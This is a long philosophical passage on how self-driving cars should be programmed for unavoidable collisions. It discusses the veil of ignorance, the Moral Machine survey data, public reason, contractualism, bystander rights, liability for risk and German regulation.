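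A designer could also hide the choosers' moral beliefs, as Rawls does when he keeps the parties from knowing what they value. The choosers would then agree. But suppose they choose a rule that makes the car swerve and sacrifice its passenger, and a woman thinks this is wrong. She can object that the choosers lacked the belief that would have made her refuse the rule. The designer can tell a rich man to ignore his wealth when judging a tax, because being rich is no evidence that the tax is unfair. The woman's belief is different, because if it is true, the rule is wrong. If the designer lets the choosers know their moral beliefs, she can recognise herself in one of them, but they will disagree again.

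Rawls addressed this problem for religion. The parties behind the veil know that they may have religious convictions, but not which ones, so they protect everyone's freedom to live by their own. This works because people of different faiths, or none, can live by their own convictions in the same community. A car, however, cannot brake to satisfy one person and swerve to satisfy another. Personal ethics settings would let passengers follow their own convictions, but would impose them on pedestrians who may not share them.

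### The Moral Machine survey

The largest record of public disagreement about collisions comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) explains that each visitor sees 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups, and chooses which. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

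For each of nine factors, they calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than its opposite.

| Whom people tended to spare | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | 0.58 |
| More lives rather than fewer | 0.51 |
| The young rather than the old | 0.49 |
| People obeying the law rather than jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of high social status rather than low | 0.35 |
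| Fit people rather than unfit | 0.16 |
| Women rather than men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 0.10 |
| Those the car would miss by staying on course | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.51 means people saved the larger group about three quarters of the time. A difference of 0.10 means they saved the pedestrians in about 55 per cent of choices and the passengers in 45 per cent.

Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three clusters: Western (North America and many European countries), Eastern (many countries in the Far East) and Southern (Latin America and countries with French influence). The clusters differed on all nine factors, in some cases strongly. People in the Eastern cluster, for example, gave much less weight to saving the young. People in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare those of high status.

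Two people who both favor the young can still want opposite outcomes if they give age different weights. If a car must hit either one child or two pensioners, the person who gives age more weight may want it to spare the child, while the other wants it to spare the pensioners. If they live in different regions, a company that runs the same cars in both regions cannot satisfy them both, and averaging their answers would produce a weight that neither of them holds.

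A veil of ignorance could settle some of these disagreements. A chooser who does not know their own social status has no selfish reason to favour higher-status people. Disagreements about age are harder to settle, because nearly everyone is young first and old later. Two people could set self-interest aside and still disagree about whether a child's death is worse than a pensioner's.

The survey may also have exaggerated some preferences by forcing people to choose. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this by adding the option of treating both groups equally. Their first study had 2,352 participants in Britain and the United States, and their second had 843 Americans. Paulo and colleagues describe both studies.

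| Answer | First study, two options | First study, equal treatment offered | Second study, equal treatment reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the young | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat young and old equally | Not offered | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more lives | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat larger and smaller groups equally | Not offered | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The equal option in the first study was the only one that did not mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die. The second study corrected this, and most people still preferred not to choose by age.

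Awad and colleagues replied with unpublished data. After the dilemmas, the website had shown 585,531 people the preferences their choices implied and let them adjust these with sliders, which had a midpoint favouring neither side. Nearly all of them moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. They also point out that "equally" could mean either ignoring people's features and staying in lane or choosing at random. Few people can have wanted a random choice between a larger and a smaller group, since it would kill the larger group half the time and only 0.3 per cent of participants preferred to save fewer lives.

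John Harris, the philosopher who devised the organ lottery, objects that asking the public how these machines should choose is like finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Paulo and colleagues think this goes too far. Majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers, whose intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's in experiments. They accept that some majorities deserve no weight. For example, if 70 per cent of a population were elderly and voted for cars to spare the elderly, the vote would show only that they were the larger group.

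A survey of preferences also leaves out people's reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that this makes moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. Someone who would spare a child because children have longer to live gives the same answer as someone who simply likes children. The first person could change their mind on learning that the child is terminally ill, and could try to persuade someone who disagrees. A designer who sees only the totals cannot tell which disagreements people might resolve by talking.

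### Choosing principles without one's moral beliefs

Gabriel accepts that moral disagreement will last. Even someone who discovered the true morality could not expect to convince everybody by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who still disagreed. He therefore thinks designers should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the correct moral theory.

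One of his proposals is to ask which principles people would choose for AI if they knew neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs. He expects them to want safe AI and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which globally means the world's poorest people.

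Most people could probably accept the first two principles, but neither helps in the swerve case, because the car is already as safe as it can be when the pedestrians appear, and both braking and swerving benefit somebody. The strong distributive principle would give an answer, but it would reopen the dispute over maximin. Gabriel does not claim his list settles such cases, and he expects people to choose different principles for different kinds of AI.

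Written guidelines for AI show a similar pattern. Gabriel cites an analysis by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found that 84 sets of guidelines were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. But the guidelines differed on what these words meant and required. Two companies could both promise fairness to pedestrians and program opposite responses to the swerve case.

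Gabriel also recognizes that a hypothetical choice may not bind anyone. He thinks voting and public discussion can provide something a thought experiment cannot, which is people's actual endorsement of the principles. This only partly answers the woman who would never have agreed to swerving. She can no longer complain that nobody consulted her, but she can still object that she voted against the rule. Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to present opinion, since whole societies have accepted serious injustices.

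### Starting from what citizens share

In his later work, Rawls used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the lasting disagreement among reasonable people about religion, morality and the good life. He thought that free institutions naturally produce this disagreement, so it does not show that some citizens are stupid or selfish. Citizens who disagree can still have an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same political principles for different reasons. One person might support a right to life because they believe God created us, and another because they believe the right makes people happier. Public reason is the practice of justifying laws by these shared principles, without relying on doctrines that other reasonable citizens reject.

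Brändle and Schmidt apply this to cars in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021). They think a collision rule needs a public justification because it affects people's rights to life and bodily integrity. A mere bargain between utilitarians and Kantians would last only until one side became stronger. A rule based on shared commitments would be more stable, and citizens could regard it as one they would have made themselves.

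Some advocates of public reason do not use the original position. They argue that a person can accept public reason without it, and that nobody has shown that the citizens of any particular society share a belief in it. This is a difficulty for designers who appeal to the veil, because the veil is just another philosophical doctrine to someone who has never accepted Rawls's idea of fairness.

Brändle and Schmidt's alternative is full reflective equilibrium, which applies Rawls's test to commitments that all reasonable citizens share. Researchers first identify these commitments, such as a right to mobility and a ban on exposing others to serious danger. These two conflict because every car journey puts somebody at risk. People then revise the commitments until they fit together, and choose the most plausible resulting system. The Moral Machine's results can provide evidence of what people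 believe, but Brändle and Schmidt say that a majority in the survey does not make a rule legitimate.

If citizens share a great deal, this process might produce a precise rule. One proposed rule is that a car should stay on course unless swerving would significantly reduce the risk to the least advantaged party. Suppose this means comparing the worst-off person under each action. In the swerve case, swerving would lower the worst chance of survival from 0.05 to 0.01, so the car would stay on course and brake. If the two figures were reversed, the car would still brake, because a gain of 4 points is hardly significant. The rule avoids the sudden reversals of Leben's algorithm, but the pedestrians could still ask why their number makes no difference.

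Their question shows how people who share moral commitments can still disagree. Everybody in the city may believe both that more deaths are worse and that a car should not be steered at somebody who is safe, but give these beliefs different weights, as Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge. Asking for the most plausible system does not help much, because a person who gives more weight to the number of deaths will find a different system plausible.

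If citizens agree on too little to justify a precise rule, Brändle and Schmidt suggest, as a stopgap, holding cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They do not much like this option, because traffic law relies on vague ideas such as anticipatory driving, which are hard to turn into software, and using it for cars would miss the chance to give machines better rules than people can follow. They also consider whether a society should ban driverless cars if it cannot agree on how they should behave. A Kantian might be unable in good conscience to ride in cars with utilitarian software, and would gradually lose access to transport as other vehicles disappeared.

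This argument is weaker now that robotaxis are carrying passengers. Neither the companies nor the cities waited for agreement on how the cars should handle collisions, and people in San Francisco who object to the cars on Kantian grounds can still take a human-driven bus. But the argument would become stronger again if human-driven vehicles became rare.

### A political question or a moral one

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that writers on trolley cases had mistaken a social choice for a problem in moral philosophy. Moral philosophy is about how individuals should act, he said, but a collision rule has to be chosen jointly by people who disagree, and they need "a kind of compromise". On this view, citizens can settle on a rule through politics, so a designer does not have to discover whether swerving is right.

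Keeling replied that if a society decided that its cars should follow immoral principles, there would be a moral reason to reject the decision. If killing somebody is worse than letting somebody die, that is a reason for the car's software to reflect the difference, whatever the majority thinks.

Brändle and Schmidt seek a position between Himmelreich's and Keeling's. On one reading, Himmelreich cares only whether people accept a rule, not whether it deserves acceptance. Brändle and Schmidt also ask Keeling how a society could identify an immoral rule without favouring one contested doctrine. Public reason is meant to address both concerns, because it begins with moral commitments that citizens already share.

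Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that Himmelreich did not go far enough, because he still presented his proposals as ethics. For them, moral questions are about what I should do about other people's interests, while political questions are about what we should do about our common ends and the means we have to achieve them. If a passenger who is late for a meeting can pay to switch off some of the car's safety features, whether the passenger ought to pay is a moral question, but whether the law should allow it is a political one. They judge political decisions by how well those decisions promote the ends the community has chosen.

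The Moral Machine's result on social status is a good test of this view. Suppose a very unequal society made the safety of its elite one of its highest goals and programmed its cars accordingly. This could be good politics by the standard of Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues. They could still call it morally bad, but they have said that moral criteria are not the right ones for choosing the rule. Keeling's reply seems better here, because nobody needs a complete moral theory to see that a car should not kill a cleaner to save a banker.

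Himmelreich's point is stronger when the moral arguments are more evenly balanced. In the swerve case, thoughtful people defend both actions, and somebody has to choose before they all agree. A vote may then be a fair way to decide, though it would not prove the winning side right.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's version of contractualism has no veil of ignorance. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The people applying this test know who they are, but they cannot insist on a rule merely because it suits them, since they want to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject.

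The test compares the reasons that people in different positions have for objecting to a principle, rather than surveying actual objections, since anybody can object to anything. A poor pedestrian can reasonably reject a rule that spares people of high status, because they could die under it and they want to live as much as a rich person does. Rules that favour people by sex or fitness fail for the same reason. Age is harder to judge, because a child who dies loses more years, while an old person may feel that a rule favouring the young treats their remaining life as worthless.

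This gives the woman who opposes swerving a better hearing than a thick veil does, because she can present her own objection. But she cannot simply say that swerving is wrong, since the test is supposed to explain what makes an act wrong. She has to describe what the rule does to somebody, for example that it uses the passenger's body as a brake for other people's benefit.

The pedestrians will have an answer, and the test does not always show whose reason is stronger. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time, and considers how many people have each complaint only when the complaints are equally serious. In the swerve case, the passenger's complaint is slightly stronger than any one pedestrian's, so the car should brake unless the two complaints are close enough to count as equal. People who disagree about whether numbers matter will probably also disagree about whether the complaints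 are that close.

### Claims and bargains

Some recent work on AI in general has shifted its focus from people's preferences to their claims. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that principles could set out the proper extent of each party's claims, and that people should settle these principles through fair social deliberation. Gabriel and Keeling develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They reject proposals that AI should simply follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these standards give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and neglect the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people it affects.

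The difference between intentions and claims matters for a robotaxi. A car that followed a passenger's intention to reach the airport quickly might pass very close to cyclists. A designer who considered claims instead would conclude that the passenger's wish to save two minutes does not entitle them to endanger a cyclist. In the swerve case, however, all five people have a claim not to be killed. Gabriel and Keeling would use a fair process to produce the principles for such conflicts, but people can also disagree about which processes are fair. For example, a city might give every resident one vote, or it might give more influence to those who walk along the most dangerous roads.

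Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should ideally do what all the affected people would agree to after unlimited discussion. Because such discussion is usually impossible, they propose that the system approximate its outcome with whatever method is worth the effort. It could follow a stored rule, simulate a negotiation, or ask people to hold a real one. They also mention modelling a veil of ignorance or an impartial spectator.

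They measure how good an agreement is by multiplying each person's gain, compared with what that person would have without it:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

The economist John Nash proposed this formula for bargaining. It favours agreements that share gains evenly. Gains of 4 and 4 multiply to 16, while gains of 7 and 1 multiply to 7, though both add up to 8. The system then chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses. A slow negotiation is worthwhile only if what it reveals about people's interests improves the result by more than this penalty.

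A car in an emergency would have to use a stored rule. But the designer has months to write that rule, so the time it takes to consult people is a poor reason not to.

The formula does not work in the swerve case, because somebody always loses. The passenger will refuse to switch from braking to swerving, and the pedestrians will refuse the reverse, so the result is whichever action the designer assumes would happen without an agreement. Levine and colleagues could apply the formula to a rule that covers years of travel, from which everyone might gain, but people who rarely ride would still gain much less than others.

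They call their approach contractualist, but they describe agreements that self-interested people make for mutual benefit, which is closer to contractarianism. They note that other standards are possible, including Scanlon's. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. This would stop a passenger with a strong bargaining position from using it against a pedestrian, but it would bring back the question of how to make deliberation impartial.

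### Whose view passes as neutral

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that the ideal of impartiality was part of the problem, because nobody can adopt a point of view that belongs to no one in particular. People who try usually carry over assumptions from their own lives. When they belong to a dominant group, few people around them will notice, and the group's outlook will pass as neutral while everyone else's seems self-interested.

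A designer who imagines being "a pedestrian" may picture a healthy adult who sees the car coming and can jump back. A blind person, or someone in a wheelchair, has different reasons to fear the car. The table for the swerve case could also overstate some people's chances of survival. If engineers trained the car's vision system mostly on pictures of one kind of person, the car might detect others later and brake too late for the table's figures to hold for them.

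Charles Mills made a related criticism in *The Racial Contract* (1997) and later essays. He argued that the social contract in modern history was in effect an agreement among white people that excluded everyone else from full equality. In his view, philosophers who imagine an ideal society from behind a veil leave this history out, and so have little to say about correcting the injustice. A designer who knows nothing of a city's past might treat a dangerous road through a poor district as a natural fact, and make otherwise fair calculations that ignore the injustice behind it.

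Designers can accept these criticisms and still aim for impartiality. Objecting that a dominant group's view passes as neutral is itself an appeal to impartiality, since someone who thought favouritism acceptable would have no reason to object. Mills himself kept the contract and proposed a thinner veil, behind which people know that their society has a history of racial injustice but not which race they belong to. They would then have a reason to choose principles that repair the damage, in case they turned out to be among its victims.

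This is a good answer to the complaint about missing history, since a designer can add to the facts known behind the veil. It is a weaker answer to Young, because a designer can add only the facts they have thought of, and a sighted engineer may not know what to ask about crossing a road blind. Young concluded that people learn to be fair by meeting others and hearing from them what they need.

### Asking the people affected

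In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues propose a way to organise such meetings. Safety engineers already write assurance cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system such as an aircraft is safe enough for a particular use. Porter and colleagues extend this method to ethics and illustrate it with an imaginary robotaxi service around a city's main railway station.

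The team first lists everyone the service affects, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, taxi drivers and the people who build the cars. For each group it records the benefits, the remaining risks and any loss of control over their lives. It then checks whether any group bears risks without receiving any benefit, which would be unfair. If pedestrians gain nothing from the robotaxis, the operator has to improve their position or compensate them. The team also checks whether the service would worsen existing inequalities, for example by leaving poor residents further from affordable transport.

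Finally, specialists and members of the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss the whole distribution and propose changes. They aim for an arrangement that nobody could reasonably reject. For example, they might agree to the service if the council publishes air quality data or if taxi drivers receive retraining.

Porter and colleagues considered asking participants to imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance, but decided it was more realistic to hold people to a shared aim than to expect them to behave as though they did not know who they were. They recognise that without the veil, the groups with the most money and the loudest voices may dominate. They therefore want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on the shared aim. This safeguard would be weaker if a company appointed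 and paid that person.

Consultation can reveal harms that designers overlook. For *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) interviewed four lorry drivers and five people who drove for Uber or Lyft. Experts in an earlier study had described driving jobs as unsatisfying and possibly unhealthy, and suggested that losing them might be a good thing. But the lorry drivers spoke of the joy of driving, and most interviewees thought their work was good for them and for society. Some also pointed out that a driver can step in or call the police when one passenger threatens another, which an engineer thinking only about crashes could easily miss.

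The nine people interviewed disagreed with one another, and they are too few to represent all drivers. One Uber or Lyft driver said that doing the job full time in one's thirties would be "an unimaginable hell", while another could not wait for cars to become fully autonomous. The second driver thought fairness meant finding the outcome with the least total harm, so the dispute between moral theories also came up in the interviews.

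Real participants also know whether they ride or walk, so consultation brings back the self-interest that the veil was meant to remove. A city could use consultation to learn what residents fear and which facts the designers have missed, and then use the veil to test the proposed rules, asking whether people would accept them without knowing their own position. The residents who were consulted should be able to check how the designers used their answers, because a summary written by the company may leave out inconvenient ones.

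Some people will still think the final rule is wrong. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that institutions have to keep managing such conflicts, and that affected communities need ways to contest decisions. For a collision rule, this could mean publishing it, reviewing it after every death and letting residents demand a new vote. The woman who opposes swerving would still have to live with a rule she rejects, but she would know the reasons for it and have a real chance to change it.

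## Bystanders, rights and fault in collision cases

A resident who wants a collision rule changed might argue that its designers should not have used a veil of ignorance. Rawls meant the veil for choosing a society's basic institutions, which distribute liberties, opportunities and wealth, whereas a collision rule applies for a second or two and distributes death and injury. The people it affects also differ in more than their chances of survival. One may be standing on the pavement, where no car should be, while another may have caused the emergency by running into the road.

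### Scale and harm

The usual reply about scale is that a collision rule is public policy. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that legislators must set the rule because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life. Companies and private individuals have no general authority to decide which strangers will die. A single rule imposed by law on every car affects everyone who uses a street, whether or not they agreed to it, much as a tax system does.

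This answer shows that people are owed a public justification for the rule, but not that the veil can provide one. Parliaments also make rules about when the police may shoot, but few people would choose those rules by asking which ones give a random citizen the best odds of survival.

The worry about harm is harder to answer. Hübner and White point out that Harsanyi wanted to distribute resources, while Gogoll and Müller apply nearly the same reasoning to killing and injuring people. A person who receives a smaller share of income that nobody yet owns has not lost something that was already theirs, but a woman killed when a car swerves into her at a bus stop has lost the life she already had.

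But the distinction between sharing benefits and imposing harms does not match the distinction between institutions and emergencies. Foot imagined a doctor with a limited supply of a drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. She thought the doctor could justifiably save the five, although the sixth patient would die. The doctor's choice determines who dies, as a collision rule does, yet counting lives seems reasonable here. It seems monstrous when the doctor has to cut up a healthy patient to save the five. How the doctor would save them matters, and someone who compares only the chances of survival will overlook it.

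### The lottery and the pavement

Comparing risks in this way can lead someone to support killing healthy people for their organs, as Harris's survival lottery shows. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million die each year for lack of an organ, and one healthy person's organs could save four of them. The lottery would kill 250 people to save the 1,000, so each person's yearly risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. A chooser who had an equal chance of being anyone and cared only about surviving would have to support it.

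Harris suggested refinements such as controlling the ages of the people killed and excluding patients who had ruined their own organs. He admitted that even with these changes, most of us would still see a moral difference between killing a healthy person and letting sick people die.

A car can be in much the same position as Harris's doctors. Suppose the wall in the swerve case is replaced by a pavement where a woman is waiting for a bus. Anyone the car hits has a 0.05 chance of survival, and everyone else has a 0.99 chance.

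| Action | Passenger | Each of the four pedestrians in the road | Woman on the pavement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.363 |
| Swerve | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.833 |

The equal-chance chooser swerves into the woman. A car that follows the leximin version of Leben's algorithm does the same, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 under both actions, but the second lowest is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.99 if it swerves. The two rules agree about hitting someone at a bus stop, although they disagreed about driving the passenger into a wall. If the woman were slightly frailer, with a 0.04 chance of surviving the impact, leximin would spare her because of her frailty, not because she was standing on the pavement.

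Gogoll and Müller's rule was to minimise harm "for all people affected", and they said in a footnote that "affected" still had to be clarified. Hübner and White reply that Gogoll and Müller's argument provides no principled way to exclude bystanders, because it treats a place on the pavement as just as likely as any other. Hübner and White also think that surveys have hidden the problem. Survey pictures usually show everybody on the road or stepping onto it, so participants rarely have to consider someone uninvolved in the emergency.

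### Two ways of being uninvolved

Hübner and White want to keep harm minimisation but add the constraint that a car may not save people involved in a collision by sacrificing someone uninvolved. They offer two accounts of what "uninvolved" means.

One account comes from Foot, who distinguished negative rights not to be harmed by others from positive rights to be helped by them. A negative right usually outweighs a positive one when the stakes are similar, however many people need help. On this account, a person is uninvolved if they would be unharmed as long as the car did nothing new. The woman on the pavement has a negative right not to have the car steered at her, and the pedestrians in its path have a positive right to be saved if possible.

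But Foot let her trolley driver steer towards the one workman because the driver would kill somebody either way, and a car that runs over four pedestrians presumably kills them too. Hübner and White suggest that the designer is more like the bystander at the switch, whom the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added to the debate. This comparison is doubtful, because the designer's company set the car in motion, whereas the bystander did not start the trolley. Even if the comparison holds, it does not help them much. Most people would allow the bystander to divert the trolley, so perhaps designers may divert the car as well.

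The other account relies on a 1976 example from Thomson. Five railway workers on the main track know it is dangerous and are paid extra for the risk. One man is picnicking on the side track because the mayor invited him and assured him it was safe. If the mayor has to decide where a runaway trolley goes, Thomson thinks he should let it hit the five, because the picnicker has a stronger claim against him than the workers do.

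People's claims in a collision case can depend on warnings, promises, consent, compensation or carelessness. On this account, a person is uninvolved if they could legitimately expect to be safe where they were and had not accepted the dangers of traffic. It may also matter that they do not benefit from self-driving cars.

Both accounts protect the woman at the bus stop, but they disagree about other people.

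| Person | Account based on rights | Account based on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Woman on the pavement beside the car's path | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Cyclist in the next lane | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Man on a park bench, in the path of a car that has left the road | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Passenger in the swerve case | Uninvolved | Involved |

The bottom row matters most to a designer. The passenger would be unharmed if the car stayed on course, so the account based on rights, taken literally, forbids driving into the wall. On the account based on claims, the passenger and the pedestrians have all entered traffic, so the constraint protects none of them and the car should swerve to minimise harm. Hübner and White leave the choice between the accounts open, because they mainly want to show that designers need some such distinction. A designer still has to choose, and the account based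 on claims looks better because it explains why the man on the bench deserves protection even though the car is already heading for him.

Their proposal also has the practical advantage of making self-driving cars easier to predict. Other drivers can easily learn that a self-driving car will never mount an occupied pavement, but they could hardly predict what a car would do if it recalculated everybody's chances each time.

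### Whether choosers behind the veil would protect bystanders

A defender of the veil can reply that the choosers could adopt this constraint themselves. They might like to know that in some places no car will ever be deliberately sent at them, and this assurance would add little to their risk. In the pavement case, expected deaths are 3.82 if the car brakes and 1.00 if it swerves. If a country of 80 million people had one such collision a year, forbidding the swerve would raise each person's yearly risk of death by about one in 28 million, which many people would accept to feel safe at a bus stop.

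The danger to bystanders would be just as remote, which weakens this reply. Allowing cars to swerve would add fewer than one bystander death a year, and people already stand next to fast traffic without much anxiety. A chooser as calm as most people would probably take the better odds.

Rawls's parties are in a stronger position, because they secure basic liberties before they consider other benefits. They would probably count freedom from being killed for one's organs among these liberties, and so reject the lottery. But each of them is more likely to be a patient who needs an organ than a healthy person chosen by the lottery, so they need a reason to rank this freedom above a patient's interest in staying alive. One possible reason is that killing is worse than letting die. That may well be true, but they would then be relying on a moral belief that does not follow from their not knowing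 who they are.

It also matters why the choosers want the constraint. If they adopt it out of fear, they should drop it once somebody reassures them. But if a government persuaded everyone to stop worrying about the lottery, Hübner and White would still think that the doctors violated the rights of the people they killed. A designer who agrees should therefore settle the constraint first, and use the veil only to choose among rules that respect it.

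### Making risk follow responsibility

Carelessness is only one of many things that can weaken a claim in Thomson's account. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, makes responsibility for the danger the main consideration. In one of his examples, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Minimising harm would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students' recklessness is the reason anybody has to be hit.

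He claims that the students are liable to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to bear this particular risk. He does not think they deserve to die. The idea comes from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence and is based on fairness. If someone's voluntary choice creates a danger, it is unfair to shift the harm to a person who had no part in creating it.

Kauppinen contrasts the students with three marathon runners who take a wrong turn because of a misleading sign. They jump over a barrier in front of a car, with good reason to believe the road is closed to traffic. They have caused the danger just as the students did, but they could not have known. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one man on the footpath and save the three. Hübner and White would protect this man on either of their accounts, but Kauppinen thinks being on the footpath gives him no special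 protection when the people in the road are equally innocent.

Kauppinen holds that a person is liable only if they could have known that their action might create a danger, acted voluntarily, and had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome. Students who ran into the road to escape a terrorist attack would not be liable, because they had no reasonable alternative. When somebody is liable, Kauppinen thinks there is a presumption in favour of shifting the risk to them if possible. Otherwise the driver should minimise harm, ignoring harms that are trivial by comparison. For example, a driver should not permanently damage a cyclist's arm to save a thousand parked cars from a rockslide.

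This points to a weakness in the equal-chance assumption. People have some control over whether they are reckless, but a chooser who imagines being any of the people in a collision treats recklessness as something that might just happen to them, like being short. Kauppinen draws on Scanlon, who thinks we have a weaker complaint about a harm if we had a real opportunity to avoid it. Someone who intends to look before crossing can accept a rule that puts more risk on people who don't look, because they can protect themselves by taking care, but they have no similar way to avoid being the woman at the bus stop.

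In the swerve case, what the car should do depends on why the four pedestrians stumbled into the road. If they ran out on a dare, the car should brake and let them bear the risk. If they could not have known better, the car should swerve, partly because there are four of them and partly because Kauppinen thinks the passenger is slightly liable too.

Kauppinen's argument about passengers concerns Jerry, who looks after his self-driving car carefully. The car malfunctions and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. It can hit her or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but unlike Janey, he chose to travel in a heavy machine that might endanger other people. A human driver in this position might be permitted to save herself, since morality may not demand such a sacrifice. The programmer, whose own life is not at stake, cannot use this excuse. Because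 Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of driving into the ravine and a one in five chance of hitting Janey.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that someone like Jerry is merely unlucky, since he did the same as every other user. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability, and adds that users resemble managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do. This is plausible for a man who owns and maintains his car, but much less so for a robotaxi passenger, who manages nothing. The company chose the software and took the fare, so it is far more responsible for the danger, but it has nobody in the car to bear the risk. A passenger who would otherwise have driven may even have made the streets safer by taking a robotaxi. Kauppinen could say that the passenger might have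 walked instead, but this would make every bus passenger liable too.

Kauppinen recognises that cars cannot easily apply his rule, because a car would have to work out what the students and the marathon runners knew and intended in order to distinguish them. He thinks people are fairly good at this, and suggests that human drivers might take over in places with many pedestrians, even if more people died in accidents overall. But robotaxis now carry passengers through such places with nobody in the driver's seat, and human drivers would have too little time to help much anyway. Ricky realises at once what the students are doing, but a real driver would usually see only three figures in the road.

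### Saving more people without counting them

Someone may reject harm minimisation and still be reluctant to let the larger group die. In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding (2020) looks for a rule that respects both reactions. She compares four options: kill fewer people, protect passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, and recognise everyone's interests. She argues that killing a smaller group to save a larger one, on the basis of numbers alone, disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. She prefers the fourth option, which will probably kill fewer people, but not on the grounds that their group is smaller.

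A rule could work like the lottery that the philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed in 2004, which gives each endangered person equal weight without adding up lives. The lottery picks one of them at random, and the rescuer saves that person along with anyone else who can then be saved. In the swerve case, the four pedestrians and the passenger would each have a one in five chance of being picked. The car would swerve if the lottery picked a pedestrian and brake if it picked the passenger, so it would have a four in five chance of swerving.

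If the car decides by a draw, the larger group sometimes loses. A draw would kill 1.59 people on average, compared with 1.03 if the car always swerved. The pedestrians could fairly ask why respect for the passenger requires a draw that leaves more people dead. Scharding's objection is strongest against a designer who treats a person as nothing more than a smaller number. A designer who considers each person's claim separately, finds the claims equally strong and only then compares the numbers is not obviously doing that.

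### German law on unavoidable collisions

Germany has had to turn these arguments into legislation. Its ethics commission reported in 2017, and Bracanović endorses the commission's ban on offsetting lives. The ninth rule, which contains that ban, also prohibited distinctions by age, sex or physical condition, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not, which is close to Hübner and White's constraint.

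The commission's members could not agree on the reasons for this rule. Their report cites a Federal Constitutional Court ruling about a hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. But the report also contains an argument very like Gogoll and Müller's, that a program which reduces the risk to every road user equally was in the interests of the people it later sacrifices, since nobody knew beforehand who they would be. The commission declined to conclude that lives could be offset against one another, but thought that minimising harm might be permissible when several people were already in imminent danger.

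Legislators adopted only part of this. Kirchmair explains that the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering somebody's life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The act contains no general ban on offsetting lives against one another and does not require the system to save the larger group.

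The government responded to Mercedes-Benz's announcement about protecting occupants by adding a requirement in a 2022 decree. If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people, it may not give lower priority to protecting those people. An EU regulation from the same year contains similar rules about personal characteristics and people outside the car.

The swerve case remains unsettled. A manufacturer may not make the car brake on the grounds that passengers matter more, but it could make the car brake for everyone, as Bracanović recommends. The decree prevents a company from ranking the woman on the pavement below its passenger, but neither the decree nor the act specifies whether a car may hit her to save four other pedestrians.

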